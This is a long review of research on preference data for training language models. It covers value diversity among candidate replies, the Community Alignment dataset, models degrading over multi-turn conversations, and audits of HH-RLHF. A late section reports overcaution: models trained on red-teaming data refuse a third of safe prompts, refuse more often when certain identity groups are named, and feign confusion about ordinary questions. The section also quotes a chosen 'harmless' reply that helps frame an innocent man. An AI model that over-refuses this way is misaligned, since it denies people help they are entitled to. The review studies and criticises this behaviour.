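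The survey probably overstates the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose Llama's default reply. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random. They may have liked it for reasons unrelated to values, but they still preferred what a model normally writes. Including these choices moved people's scores towards self-expression, though many people still scored on the survival side and the traditional dimension stayed balanced.

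Leaving out those choices also makes individual scores noisy. A typical participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each. With 61% of choices left out, an American's position on a dimension is based on about three prompts. Someone who picked at random among the three remaining replies would score one-third or lower 37% of the time, and two-thirds or higher just as often. Some of the apparent variety in people's values is therefore due to chance, although chance can't explain why the models all lean the same way.

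### Getting one model to disagree with itself

Developers usually generate candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times. The model picks each token with some randomness, set by the temperature, so the answers differ in wording but often express the same values. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to chat with someone who was procrastinating, all four replies began with "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind.

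Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. A single model writes all four candidates together, prompted to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". Given this prompt, GPT-4o wrote one reply to the procrastinator that offered to talk through the unfinished task and another that defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation.

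The researchers measured coverage, the share of candidate sets with at least one reply expressing a given value. Averaged across models, coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentions neither.

Taking more ordinary samples is a poor substitute, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each reply has the same independent chance *p* of expressing traditional values. The chance that a set of four contains at least one such reply is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. If that chance is 15%, *p* is about 4%, and raising the chance to 60% would take about 23 replies per prompt, which is more than any rater would want to read.

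### What models could learn from the candidates

DPO trains a model on the contrast between chosen and rejected replies, so it should work poorly for teaching a value that both replies express equally. To test this, the researchers made three versions of PRISM's opening turns. One kept the original replies from 21 models, one used four independent replies from Llama 3.3, and one used negatively correlated replies from Llama 3.3. In all three, GPT-4o replaced the human raters and chose the reply that best expressed a target value.

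They then tried to steer two Llama models towards each value in four ways: showing the model ten examples in its prompt, SFT, SFT followed by DPO, and SFT followed by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own replies. GPT-4o judged how often the result expressed the value better than the original model did. An unchanged model would score 50%. For the 8-billion-parameter model after DPO, the win rates were:

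| Target value | Independent replies, one model | Original PRISM replies, 21 models | Negatively correlated replies, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* summarises the fine-tuning results as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%. That range fits most of the results but is too high for secular-rational values, where negatively correlated replies gave between 54% and 70% across all methods and both models. Llama already leaned towards secular-rational values, which may have left less room to improve. Putting examples in the prompt was also less effective than fine-tuning. When the target was survival values, the smaller model reached only 43% with this method, which was worse than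 with PRISM's original replies.

The GRPO comparison was not quite even, because the researchers often needed a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model on the first two versions of the data. Without it, training produced models that refused requests or answered "no" to almost everything. A stronger penalty also keeps the win rate near 50%. Where the penalties were equal, negatively correlated replies still did better. For traditional values in the smaller model, GRPO reached a win rate of 51% with independent replies from Llama and 83% with negatively correlated ones.

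The researchers wanted to find out whether a model could learn GPT-4o's preference from each set of candidates. GPT-4o both labelled the data and scored the results, which would be a serious flaw in a test of whether people liked the new models. Its mistakes matter less here because it labelled all three versions. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that similar candidates can hide a preference, but it doesn't show that real raters would choose consistently by these values or be happier with the trained models.

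Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions also leave out a lot, including humour, bluntness and views on animal welfare. This hardly weakens the negative result, since a dataset that can't teach a model such broad values is unlikely to teach it subtler ones. The researchers acknowledge that their positive result is weaker, because better coverage of these dimensions doesn't guarantee better coverage of others. The experiment used only opening turns, so it can't show whether a fixed budget is better spent on varied candidates or longer conversations.

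### Community Alignment

Meta released the dataset in July 2025 with almost 200,000 comparisons. A second round of collection, aimed at groups the first had missed, brought the total to 233,319 in the version described in February 2026. The 3,603 raters lived in the same five countries as the people surveyed, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

Community Alignment shows that a dataset can have several turns without losing variety among the candidate replies. Its conversations lasted two to four turns. In the first turn, raters chose among three negatively correlated replies and one default reply, all from Llama 3.3. In later turns, all four replies were negatively correlated. In PRISM, by contrast, the later candidates came from a single model, and their scores were closer together.

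Raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, compared with £9 for PRISM's raters. Their instructions were to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. For 44% of comparisons, they also explained their choice in writing. Meta removed more than 350 people who failed its quality checks. In one check, raters saw a request for a school essay with one relevant reply and others about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. The number of conversations per rater also makes the data useful for studying personalization.

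The sample was not representative, despite good pay and careful recruitment. In India, 69% of raters were men and over 80% had completed post-secondary education. In the United States, raters who described themselves as left-leaning outnumbered those on the right by about two to one. Raters over 55 struggled with the software and sometimes needed help by video call. Everyone had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and Meta's auditors needed to read the explanations. Meta also offers a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country, but couldn't also balance it by education.

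### Was it the first with several raters per prompt?

The paper incorrectly calls Community Alignment the first preference dataset, apart from one devoted to safety, in which several people judged the same prompts. HelpSteer2, from Wang and colleagues, and MultiPref already had several raters per pair. HelpSteer2 first came with only combined scores, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual judgments for both datasets in *Diverging Preferences*, nine months before Community Alignment appeared. The paper also names OpenAssistant as the only other open multilingual human preference dataset its researchers knew of, although Wang and colleagues had released HelpSteer3-Preference in May 2025.

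The amount of overlap among raters is new. When ten or more people judge the same prompt, researchers can distinguish an even split from one unusual opinion. Community Alignment also asked raters for their personal preferences, while HelpSteer2 gave them written criteria, so disagreement means different things in the two datasets.

The older datasets also complicate the argument about values, because much of the disagreement between their raters is about length and formatting. Zhang and colleagues found that raters' preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. They read samples of these pairs to identify the causes, and a pair could have more than one. Length was a factor in about 40% of the sampled pairs, formatting in 20–32%, and an unclear request in about 20%. Whether to answer or refuse was a factor in only about 5%.

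Defenders of more varied candidates reasonably answer that raters can't disagree about values when all the replies express the same ones. Community Alignment's shared prompts could help settle the matter, but Meta instructed the model that generated them to avoid politics, health, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. Raters could raise these subjects in their own messages, but those conversations don't show how ten people would judge the same replies.

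## Does multi-turn training data improve conversation?

Models do worse when a task is spread over several messages than when it is given in one. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the difference by splitting up 600 ordinary test instructions. One was a maths problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour while some of them melt. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before he's ready. Later messages add the rate, the target and the melting, with at most one new fact in each.

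GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It had the full list of facts, picked the one that best fitted the conversation, and rephrased it. Fifteen models attempted six kinds of task, including code, database queries, maths and summaries. Each model made ten attempts at every instruction in every format, for a total of over 200,000 conversations.

Scores fell by 39% on average when the instruction came in pieces across several messages. Rewording can't explain much of this, because models kept 95% of their original score when they got the same pieces in a single bulleted message. The test was also lenient, since models often had several chances to answer and the conversation ended as soon as they got one right. The loss varied widely by task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 78.0 to 65.6 on code, but from 95.4 to 33.3 on writing commands for software tools.

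Models did worse in conversation mostly because they became less consistent. Laban and colleagues used the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on each instruction to represent its good attempts, and the 10th percentile to represent its bad ones. In conversation, the scores for good attempts fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled, to about 50 points. Two messages were enough to cause the problem, and reasoning models were affected as badly as the others.

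Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document just as well when they received it two sentences at a time. They could translate each new piece without rethinking the earlier ones, and Laban and colleagues call such conversations episodic. They argue that most multi-turn tests are episodic and therefore make models look better at conversation than they are.

ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, gave the paper an Outstanding Paper award and remarked on the gap between most training data and the way people use models. But the experiment tested models that were already trained, so it can't show that single-turn data caused the weakness, let alone single-turn preference data.

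### Have newer models fixed it?

Newer models lose less accuracy, but the drop is still large. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested five models on the same six kinds of task. Compared with complete instructions, conversation lowered scores on a 100-point scale by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. OpenAI's 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Luna, therefore lost about 30% less than its 2024 model, GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but didn't have the smallest loss, so a model that is better at single prompts isn't necessarily steadier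 in conversation.

Other tests from 2026 give a mixed picture:

- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same kind of drop on questions that require combining several facts, whether or not the model could search documents.
- In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an outdated price after the user had revised it several times. Grok 4.5 correctly recalled that a user had a cat and that lilies are toxic to cats, then recommended other flowers that are toxic to cats.
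- *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 on opening questions and 59.0 on the first follow-up. These are different questions, however, and the follow-ups may simply be harder.
- In *CAPITU* (2026), a test in Brazilian Portuguese that adds new instructions at each of three turns, Gemini 3 Pro got every turn right in 95% of conversations and GPT-5-mini in 96%.

Leading models can evidently keep to a growing list of explicit instructions. They have more trouble when a new message changes the whole answer.

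### Earlier replies get in the way

A model that receives an incomplete request tends to guess the rest and answer anyway, then build on that answer even after the user supplies the missing facts. To test whether a reminder would help, Laban and colleagues ended the conversation with a message that repeated everything the user had said. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6. The model scored 90.9 when given the same facts in a fresh conversation, so something in the old conversation was still lowering its score.

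*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* tested how a model's earlier replies affect its last one. The researchers replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its last reply again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 51% of failed conversations but made 15% of successful ones fail. The average gain was only 2.7 points because the effect differed so much by task. Scores rose by 22 points on tool commands but fell by 13 on code, where earlier drafts are often useful. Padding the replacements to the length of the original replies made no difference, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the conversation.

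These results suggest two ways to train a better model. It could learn to give better early replies, such as asking a question instead of guessing, which requires labels that account for what happens later in the conversation. Or it could learn to recover from a bad early reply, which final-turn pairs can teach in principle.

### AIR: multi-turn contexts at equal size

*AIR* compared preference pairs with and without earlier conversation. Each training run used 30,000 pairs, so multi-turn examples replaced single-turn ones instead of adding to them. The prompts came from ShareGPT, 17 open models wrote the replies, and a language model scored them from 0 to 9. The study then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through SFT.

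The multi-turn pairs added 0.7 on the second turn of MT-Bench, the set of 80 two-turn questions, and nothing on single-turn tests. The gain is probably 0.7 out of 100, since *AIR* converts scores to a 100-point scale for averaging and calls the gain marginal. On MT-Bench's usual 10-point scale, 0.7 would be nearly as much as the whole benefit of DPO in another *AIR* experiment, where DPO raised the score from 6.38 to 7.20.

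Low-quality conversations may have limited the gain. In one sample prompt from the paper, a user asks for summaries of two marketing courses, and the assistant answers both times with the same remark about liking lemon juice. This example may not be typical, but a model would learn little about conversation from contexts like it. The researchers also concede that current benchmarks give little weight to multi-turn ability.

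### TurnWise: the same request with and without a conversation

Graf and colleagues built a test to isolate the effect of earlier conversation. They took single prompts from AlpacaEval and added up to seven related requests before each one, with replies from a strong model. In one example, the final prompt asks the model to describe a winning play as a sports commentator would, and an earlier message asks about memorable winning plays in sports history. Every message makes sense alone, so the same final request can be tested with and without the conversation before it.

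The test produces two scores, both with GPT-4.1 as judge:

- **Self-comparison:** how often the judge prefers the model's reply in the conversation to the same model's reply to the single prompt. A score of 50% means the conversation made no difference, and a lower one means it made the reply worse.
- **Absolute score:** how often the judge prefers the model's reply in the conversation to GPT-4's reply to the single prompt, adjusted for length. Comparing this with the model's ordinary AlpacaEval score gives another measure of the gap.

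| Model | Self-comparison | Absolute score | AlpacaEval (single prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.9 | 36.8 | 42.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0 | 52.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2 | 83.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2 | 18.7 | 16.3 |

GPT-5.2 has almost no gap between its single-prompt and conversational replies, GPT-5 Chat has a clear one, and the larger Olmo model does worst. But the two measures sometimes give different results. Llama 3.1 8B's absolute score was slightly higher in conversation, yet its conversational replies lost to its own single-prompt answers 60% of the time. Length may be one reason, because only the absolute score adjusts for it. A reply late in a conversation can reasonably be shorter than an answer to a single prompt, and a judge that favors long answers would rate it lower.

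### Training on TurnWise conversations

Graf and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on synthetic conversations. Some combined separately written user messages, as in the test. Others were "self-talk", in which a language model plays the user and reacts to the assistant's previous reply. For preference training, the researchers paired a strong model with a weak one, as Olmo 3's developers had, using GPT-4.1 with GPT-3.5 or Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B. The researchers added the resulting data to Olmo 3's full preference dataset.

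In the table below, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

| Training | Self-comparison | Absolute | AlpacaEval | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 30.1 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| SFT + 10,000 stacked | 42.9 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| SFT + 20,000 mixed | 42.7 | 22.2 | 24.8 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
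| DPO, no multi-turn data | 35.0 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| DPO + 10,000 stacked | 41.2 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| DPO + 10,000 mixed | 40.9 | 38.7 | 44.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| DPO + 20,000 mixed | 44.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

("Mixed" means stacked conversations and self-talk together.)

With 20,000 added conversations, DPO raised the self-comparison score from 35.0 to 44.2 without lowering scores on the single-turn tests. The paper's headline improvement of about 12 points comes from SFT, which lowered IFEval and MMLU by around five points each. Graf and colleagues suspect that SFT depends more than DPO does on the quality of the replies it imitates. The multi-turn format doesn't seem to have caused the drops. SFT on 10,000 mixed conversations lowered IFEval to 72.8 and MMLU to 63.2, while SFT on the same conversations cut to one turn lowered them to 73.0 and 59.7.

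They ran the same control for DPO, and it changes how the main result looks. They took the 10,000 mixed conversations and trained on versions cut to different lengths:

| Added to DPO | Self-comparison | Absolute | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.0 | 37.4 | 42.8 |
| 10,000, cut to one turn | 38.9 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| 10,000, up to two turns | 41.6 | 38.1 | 45.8 |
| 10,000, up to four turns | 42.9 | 39.3 | 45.0 |
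| 10,000, up to eight turns | 40.9 | 38.7 | 44.9 |

Single-turn data alone raised the self-comparison score by 3.9 points, about two-thirds of the 5.9-point gain from full conversations. The absolute scores for conversation were almost the same, at 38.6 with single-turn data and 38.7 with multi-turn data. For single prompts, single-turn data was much better, scoring 50.1 against 44.9.

This also makes the remaining difference in self-comparison harder to interpret. Each model is compared with its own single-prompt answers, and those answers improved more for the model trained on single-turn data. Some of the advantage of multi-turn data may therefore come from comparison with weaker answers. The scores are also from single runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

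The best result came from 20,000 conversations. The absolute score rose by 6.0 points and the AlpacaEval score by only 1.9, as one would expect if multi-turn data specifically helped conversation. But without a control run on 20,000 single-turn examples, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the data being multi-turn.

### Why AIR and TurnWise seem to disagree

*AIR* found almost no benefit from multi-turn data, while *TurnWise* calls it vital. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured the benefit. *AIR* used MT-Bench, which scores the quality of a second reply, and that depends mostly on the model's general ability. *TurnWise* controls for general ability by comparing the model with itself, so it can detect a smaller effect. Its conversations are also longer, with up to eight user messages instead of two.

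The two studies also used different data. *AIR* used ShareGPT conversations, some of them apparently poor, and had an AI judge choose between replies. Graf and colleagues wrote coherent conversations for their study and used replies from a strong and a weak model. They also added their conversations to a large dataset, whereas *AIR* replaced one kind of pair with another.

Graf and colleagues also found almost no benefit from the extra turns when they held the number of examples fixed and scored the replies against an outside standard, as *AIR* did. The two experiments therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Multi-turn contexts probably narrow the gap between a model's replies in conversation and its replies to single prompts, but there is little evidence that they improve conversation more than the same number of good single-turn pairs would.

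Neither experiment used training data aimed at the weakness Laban and colleagues found. TurnWise's test is episodic in their sense, because each message makes sense alone and the model never has to piece a request together from several messages. A model could score 50% on it and still do badly when a user gives the details of a request one at a time.

### MUSIC's reward model

*MUSIC* tests pairs that differ over several turns, made by having one assistant repeatedly answer a slightly wrong question. The researchers trained two reward models from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, one with the 31,000 MUSIC pairs and one without. To test each reward model, they had Gemma write two, four or eight candidate replies at every turn of a conversation, and the reward model picked one to continue from. After three turns, Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the conversations.

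Gemini preferred the conversations guided by the MUSIC reward model, and the model's advantage generally grew with the number of candidate responses. That is a good sign, because the reward model's choices affect the result more when there are more candidates. Accuracy on RewardBench, which is mostly single-turn, also rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly, from 91.9% to 91.6%.

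The researchers suggest that coherent conversations taught the reward model something about reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the model had seen more data. MUSIC's rejected replies are competent answers to the wrong question, and learning to spot them should also help with single prompts. The experiment has no control with 31,000 extra single-turn pairs made in the same way, and the results from TurnWise show how much such a control can matter.

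### Using single-turn answers as anchors

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, directly addressed the problem of instructions split across turns. They used GPT-4o to trace the causes of wrong final answers, and it attributed 70–90% of them to wrong or misleading earlier replies. Models followed their previous reasoning about as closely when it was bad as when it was good.

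Their training method relies on the fact that the model can usually solve the problem when it gets all the facts at once. It works as follows:

1. Split maths problems into pieces and have the model work through them in conversation.
2. Keep the conversations in which the model does worse than it would with the whole problem in one message.
3. Have the model write several new final replies to each of these conversations.
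4. Score each reply and make the high-scoring ones more likely, using GRPO.

The score is:

reward = correctness + anchor / G

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and G is the number of replies in the group. The anchor measures how likely the original model would be to write this reply if it were shown the whole problem in one message. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each token in the reply. For example, a reply with only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, would have an anchor of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Dividing by G keeps the anchor small enough that a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

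Chen and colleagues also tried ordinary DPO on final-turn pairs, with a correct answer from the single-message version as the chosen reply and the model's own mistake in the conversation as the rejected one. The table shows average accuracy over three tests: maths problems given in pieces, code problems given in pieces, and maths problems in which the user first gives wrong facts and then corrects them.

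| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | GRPO, correctness only | GRPO with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.9 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.0 | 58.1 | 48.9 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.2 | 69.3 | 66.7 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8 | 42.1 | 37.5 | 47.3 | 49.8 |

DPO made two of the four models worse and barely changed the others. It did particular damage when the user corrected earlier facts, lowering Llama's accuracy from 58.5% to 36.8%. This suggests that adding final-turn pairs may not be enough, though the way the researchers built the pairs may be partly responsible. *AIR* found that DPO performs very badly when every chosen reply comes from an outside source and every rejected reply comes from the model itself, perhaps because the model learns to recognise the source. The pairs used here have a similar imbalance, since every chosen reply was written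 without the conversation as context and every rejected one with it.

Reinforcement learning helped every model, and most of the gain came from rewarding correct answers. Anchors added another 2 to 5 points. The training used only maths, but accuracy on code also rose, from 37.0% to 55.2% for Qwen3 4B. A version that used the anchor alone, without checking answers, did about as well as the full method. This version is promising for requests with no single right answer, although Chen and colleagues didn't test it on open-ended conversation.

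The method changes only the last reply and never compares whole conversations, so for this weakness, models seem able to learn to recover from bad early replies without learning to avoid them. Chen and colleagues also tested CollabLLM, which learns from simulated conversations to ask useful questions. It scored 43.3% on the maths problems, compared with 44.3% for the untrained Llama model and 65.4% for the Llama model trained with anchors. Asking questions helps little on this test because the simulated user eventually supplies every missing fact. CollabLLM's approach could help more with real users who don't volunteer information.

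### Can synthetic conversations replace human ones?

All the training experiments in this section rely on AI judgments or automatic checks, and most use synthetic conversations. In two of them, the same model helped make the data and judged the results. GPT-4.1 wrote TurnWise's user messages and many of its preferred replies. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote both sides of MUSIC's conversations and also simulated the user in the test. If either model's judgments are biased, training could reproduce that bias, and it would then be scored as an improvement.

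TurnWise's self-comparison is partly protected from this because it compares a model's replies in conversation with its own single-prompt answers, and learning to write like GPT-4.1 should improve both. The absolute scores and MUSIC's main result don't have this protection. *MUSIC* acknowledges that its judge may miss things people care about and suggests checking the results with human ratings.

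The TurnWise test also resembles its training data, because both stack related requests that each make sense alone. This may be why self-talk did no better than stacked messages, even though the user in self-talk reacts to the last reply, which is more realistic. Graf and colleagues based their design on over 200 real conversations, in which people mostly refined one piece of work or explored a topic. But their stacked messages leave out much of what makes real conversations difficult, such as users changing their minds.

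Whether synthetic conversations are good enough probably depends on the skill. To teach a model to combine facts from several messages, a simulated user only has to supply the facts, and a program can often check the answer. Chen and colleagues got large gains this way with no human data. To teach a model when a question becomes annoying, or how much of an earlier answer to repeat, a simulated user has to predict how people would react, which human data would record directly. The best evidence that training on such predictions helps with real users is still CollabLLM's trial with 201 workers, which covered only document writing.

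### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have spent equal budgets on human single-turn and human multi-turn preferences and compared the resulting models. *AIR* matched the number of pairs but used an AI judge. Graf and colleagues matched the number of examples in their shortened versions, also without human raters. Shani and colleagues found that judgments of whole conversations worked better than judgments of single turns, but Gemini made the judgments. *InterMT* has human ratings of both kinds, but only for conversations with pictures, and it describes multi-turn preference data as underexplored. Lambert also lists basic questions about how to collect such data as unresolved.

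The experiment would be simple. Researchers could divide raters at random into three groups. One group would compare replies to opening messages, another would hold live conversations and choose a reply at every turn, and the third would choose between finished conversations. Researchers would pay each group for the same number of hours, rather than the same number of labels, because whole conversations take longer to read. They would then train a copy of the same model on each group's choices and have new people talk to the three copies without knowing which was which.

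## What raters' choices reward, and what models learn from them

A model trained on preference data, whether single-turn or multi-turn, learns from whatever separates the chosen replies from the rejected ones. Raters rarely write down their reasons, so researchers must infer them from the choices. Their audits have found preferences that no developer asked for, including a strong dislike of advice about sustainability.

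### Values in HH-RLHF

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, sorted conversations by the main human value at stake in each. To get a list of values, they searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, and collected 2,361 articles. They kept the 120 that discussed values relevant to AI and grouped their themes into seven categories. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF, after a trial on 200 shared examples in which they agreed closely (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The results were:

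- **Information seeking** (37.0%): facts for immediate use, such as where to get a flu vaccination.
- **Wisdom and knowledge** (30.7%): understanding for its own sake.
- **Duty and accountability** (9.5%): obligations to society, as when the assistant discourages a robbery.
- **Civility and tolerance** (7.6%): courtesy, restraint and respect for other groups.
- **Empathy and helpfulness** (6.1%): support for someone in difficulty.
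- **Well-being and peace** (5.9%): health, happiness and security.
- **Justice, human and animal rights** (3.1%): fairness, freedom and protection from abuse.

Obi and colleagues used these labels to train a classifier based on RoBERTa, a small language model often used for sorting text. When people checked 500 of the classifier's labels, 84% were right, though it was noticeably worse at recognising empathy and well-being. They ran it on all of HH-RLHF and on two other collections: OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, which has answers from a model that could browse the web, and a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4. The table gives the shares for three of the values.

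| Value | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% | 66.6% |
| Information seeking | 31.7% | 31.8% | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Justice and rights | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.04% | 0.2% |

Obi and colleagues reasonably worry that a model can't learn much about justice from so few examples, but the percentages mostly describe what people asked about. The vaccination example is labeled "information seeking" even though the assistant recommends a clinic in Binghamton, New York, without knowing where the user lives. For WebGPT, the classifier received the first of the two answers, whether or not raters had preferred it.

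The chosen and rejected columns for HH-RLHF are almost identical, but this is weak evidence that the dataset has hardly any value gap (a difference between chosen and rejected replies in the values they express), because the test could easily have missed one. The classifier read at most 128 tokens of each example, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of about 155 tokens before the last reply begins. If the classifier started at the top, as such classifiers normally do, it often never reached the last reply, which is the only text that differs between the two sides.

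### What the "harmless" choices look like

Chehbouni and colleagues read the replies themselves. They wanted to know what a model sees when it trains on the chosen side of HH-RLHF's red-teaming data, in which workers tried to provoke a weak model of 2022 into misbehaving. They worked out three categories from 400 conversations, then sorted a random sample of about 4,200, a tenth of the total:

- **Acceptable** (11.8%): the assistant refuses for reasons of safety, or explains why the request is harmful.
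- **Unhelpful** (44.5%): the assistant does no harm only because it fails. It misunderstands, repeats the question, asks for more information or produces nonsense.
- **Harmful** (43.7%): the assistant helps with the harmful request or insults a minority group, and the other reply was worse.

In one conversation, a user who claims to be a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man. The reply chosen as "harmless" asks whether the user has any homeless friends to pick instead. The rejected reply suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an illusion of choice, because the worker had no good reply to choose.

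Only one person labelled each conversation in the main sample. When the researchers relabelled 400 conversations, agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.50), but the number judged acceptable was similar, at 54 in one round and 60 in the other. The overall percentages are therefore more reliable than any single label.

The categories also fit some conversations badly. Anthropic hadn't defined harm, and some workers' attempts at red-teaming were innocent, such as asking what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup. A friendly answer to that question isn't a refusal, a failure or harmful. Even so, the share of good refusals would have to be several times higher for the dataset to count as a collection of good behaviour.

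Other safety datasets have some of the same problems. Annotators for BeaverTails, a later collection built partly from Anthropic's red-teaming data, checked each reply against 14 kinds of harm and judged 45% of the preferred replies harmful. A small hand-written test from the BIG-bench project did better, with 62% of its "harmless" examples acceptable.

A model can still learn from a preference pair whose chosen reply is bad, as long as the rejected reply is worse. But in the detective example, both replies offer ways to frame an innocent man, so the model would have to learn not to help from a pair in which both replies do.

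### Training on those choices

To see what models learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three models on each of three versions of HH-RLHF. One version had only the helpfulness data, another had all the data, and the third left out the roughly 4% of pairs whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They trained each model with SFT on the chosen replies and then with DPO.

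The test was XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look dangerous. Each model answered every prompt 25 times. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Training data | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| GPT-2 Large | Everything | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | Identity terms removed | 49.2% | 23.2% |
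| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 1.4% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Everything | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Identity terms removed | 39.3% | 17.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 1.0% | 0.13% |
| OPT 2.7B | Everything | 62.5% | 26.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Identity terms removed | 59.3% | 21.4% |

All three models clearly learned to refuse from the red-teaming data, including when they should have answered. After training on all the data, GPT-2 Large refused about a third of the safe prompts.

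Refusals also depended on who the prompt mentioned. The researchers put each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe prompts about absurd forms of discrimination. GPT-2 Large refused 92% of the time when the term was "African American" and 88% when it was "Hispanic", but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". This roughly follows the data, where "old" and "young" appear more in the helpfulness conversations and "Muslim" and "Jewish" more in the red-teaming ones. Removing the identity terms lowered refusals for nearly every group.

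The association between certain groups and refusal is convincing, but the filter doesn't isolate it perfectly. Filtering also made every model refuse fewer *unsafe* prompts, so some of the change may come from having less red-teaming data. The 92% refusal rate is for strange questions about discrimination, not ordinary questions that mention African Americans.

A bigger limitation is how the experiment identifies refusals. A program searched each answer, cut off at 50 tokens, for phrases such as "I'm sorry". When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia produced an apology and a statement that it didn't understand the question. One would expect this from a model trained on chosen replies that are often failures, but it isn't a refusal in the usual sense. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2 Large's answers after training on all the data and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness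 data alone.

In a separate test that didn't depend on these phrases, the models continued toxic openings from web pages, 25 times per opening, and a classifier checked the continuations for toxic text. The chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 54% to 16% for GPT-2 Large, and fell less for the other two models. The data did make the models safer by this measure, though a confused answer also counts as non-toxic.

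All three models are small and old. The researchers chose them because a newer model might already have had safety training, which would make the results harder to interpret. A modern model might learn better behavior from the same pairs, since it can already recognize a sensible refusal. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of DPO.

Bai and colleagues mentioned the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as a limitation of their own data. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite this work and found that half treated the conflict as a general consequence of making models safe. Some of the conflict is unavoidable, because a model can't both explain how to poison someone and refuse to. But a model that claims not to understand a question about contracts makes nobody safer, and better data should be able to remove that part of the conflict.

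### Finding preferences without choosing them first

Both audits sorted conversations into categories that people had defined. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a three-step method for finding categories automatically.

1. **Find how the replies differ.** An embedding model turns each reply into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers subtract one reply's numbers from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small network that has to rebuild its input from a short list of features, most of them zero. Here it has 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair.
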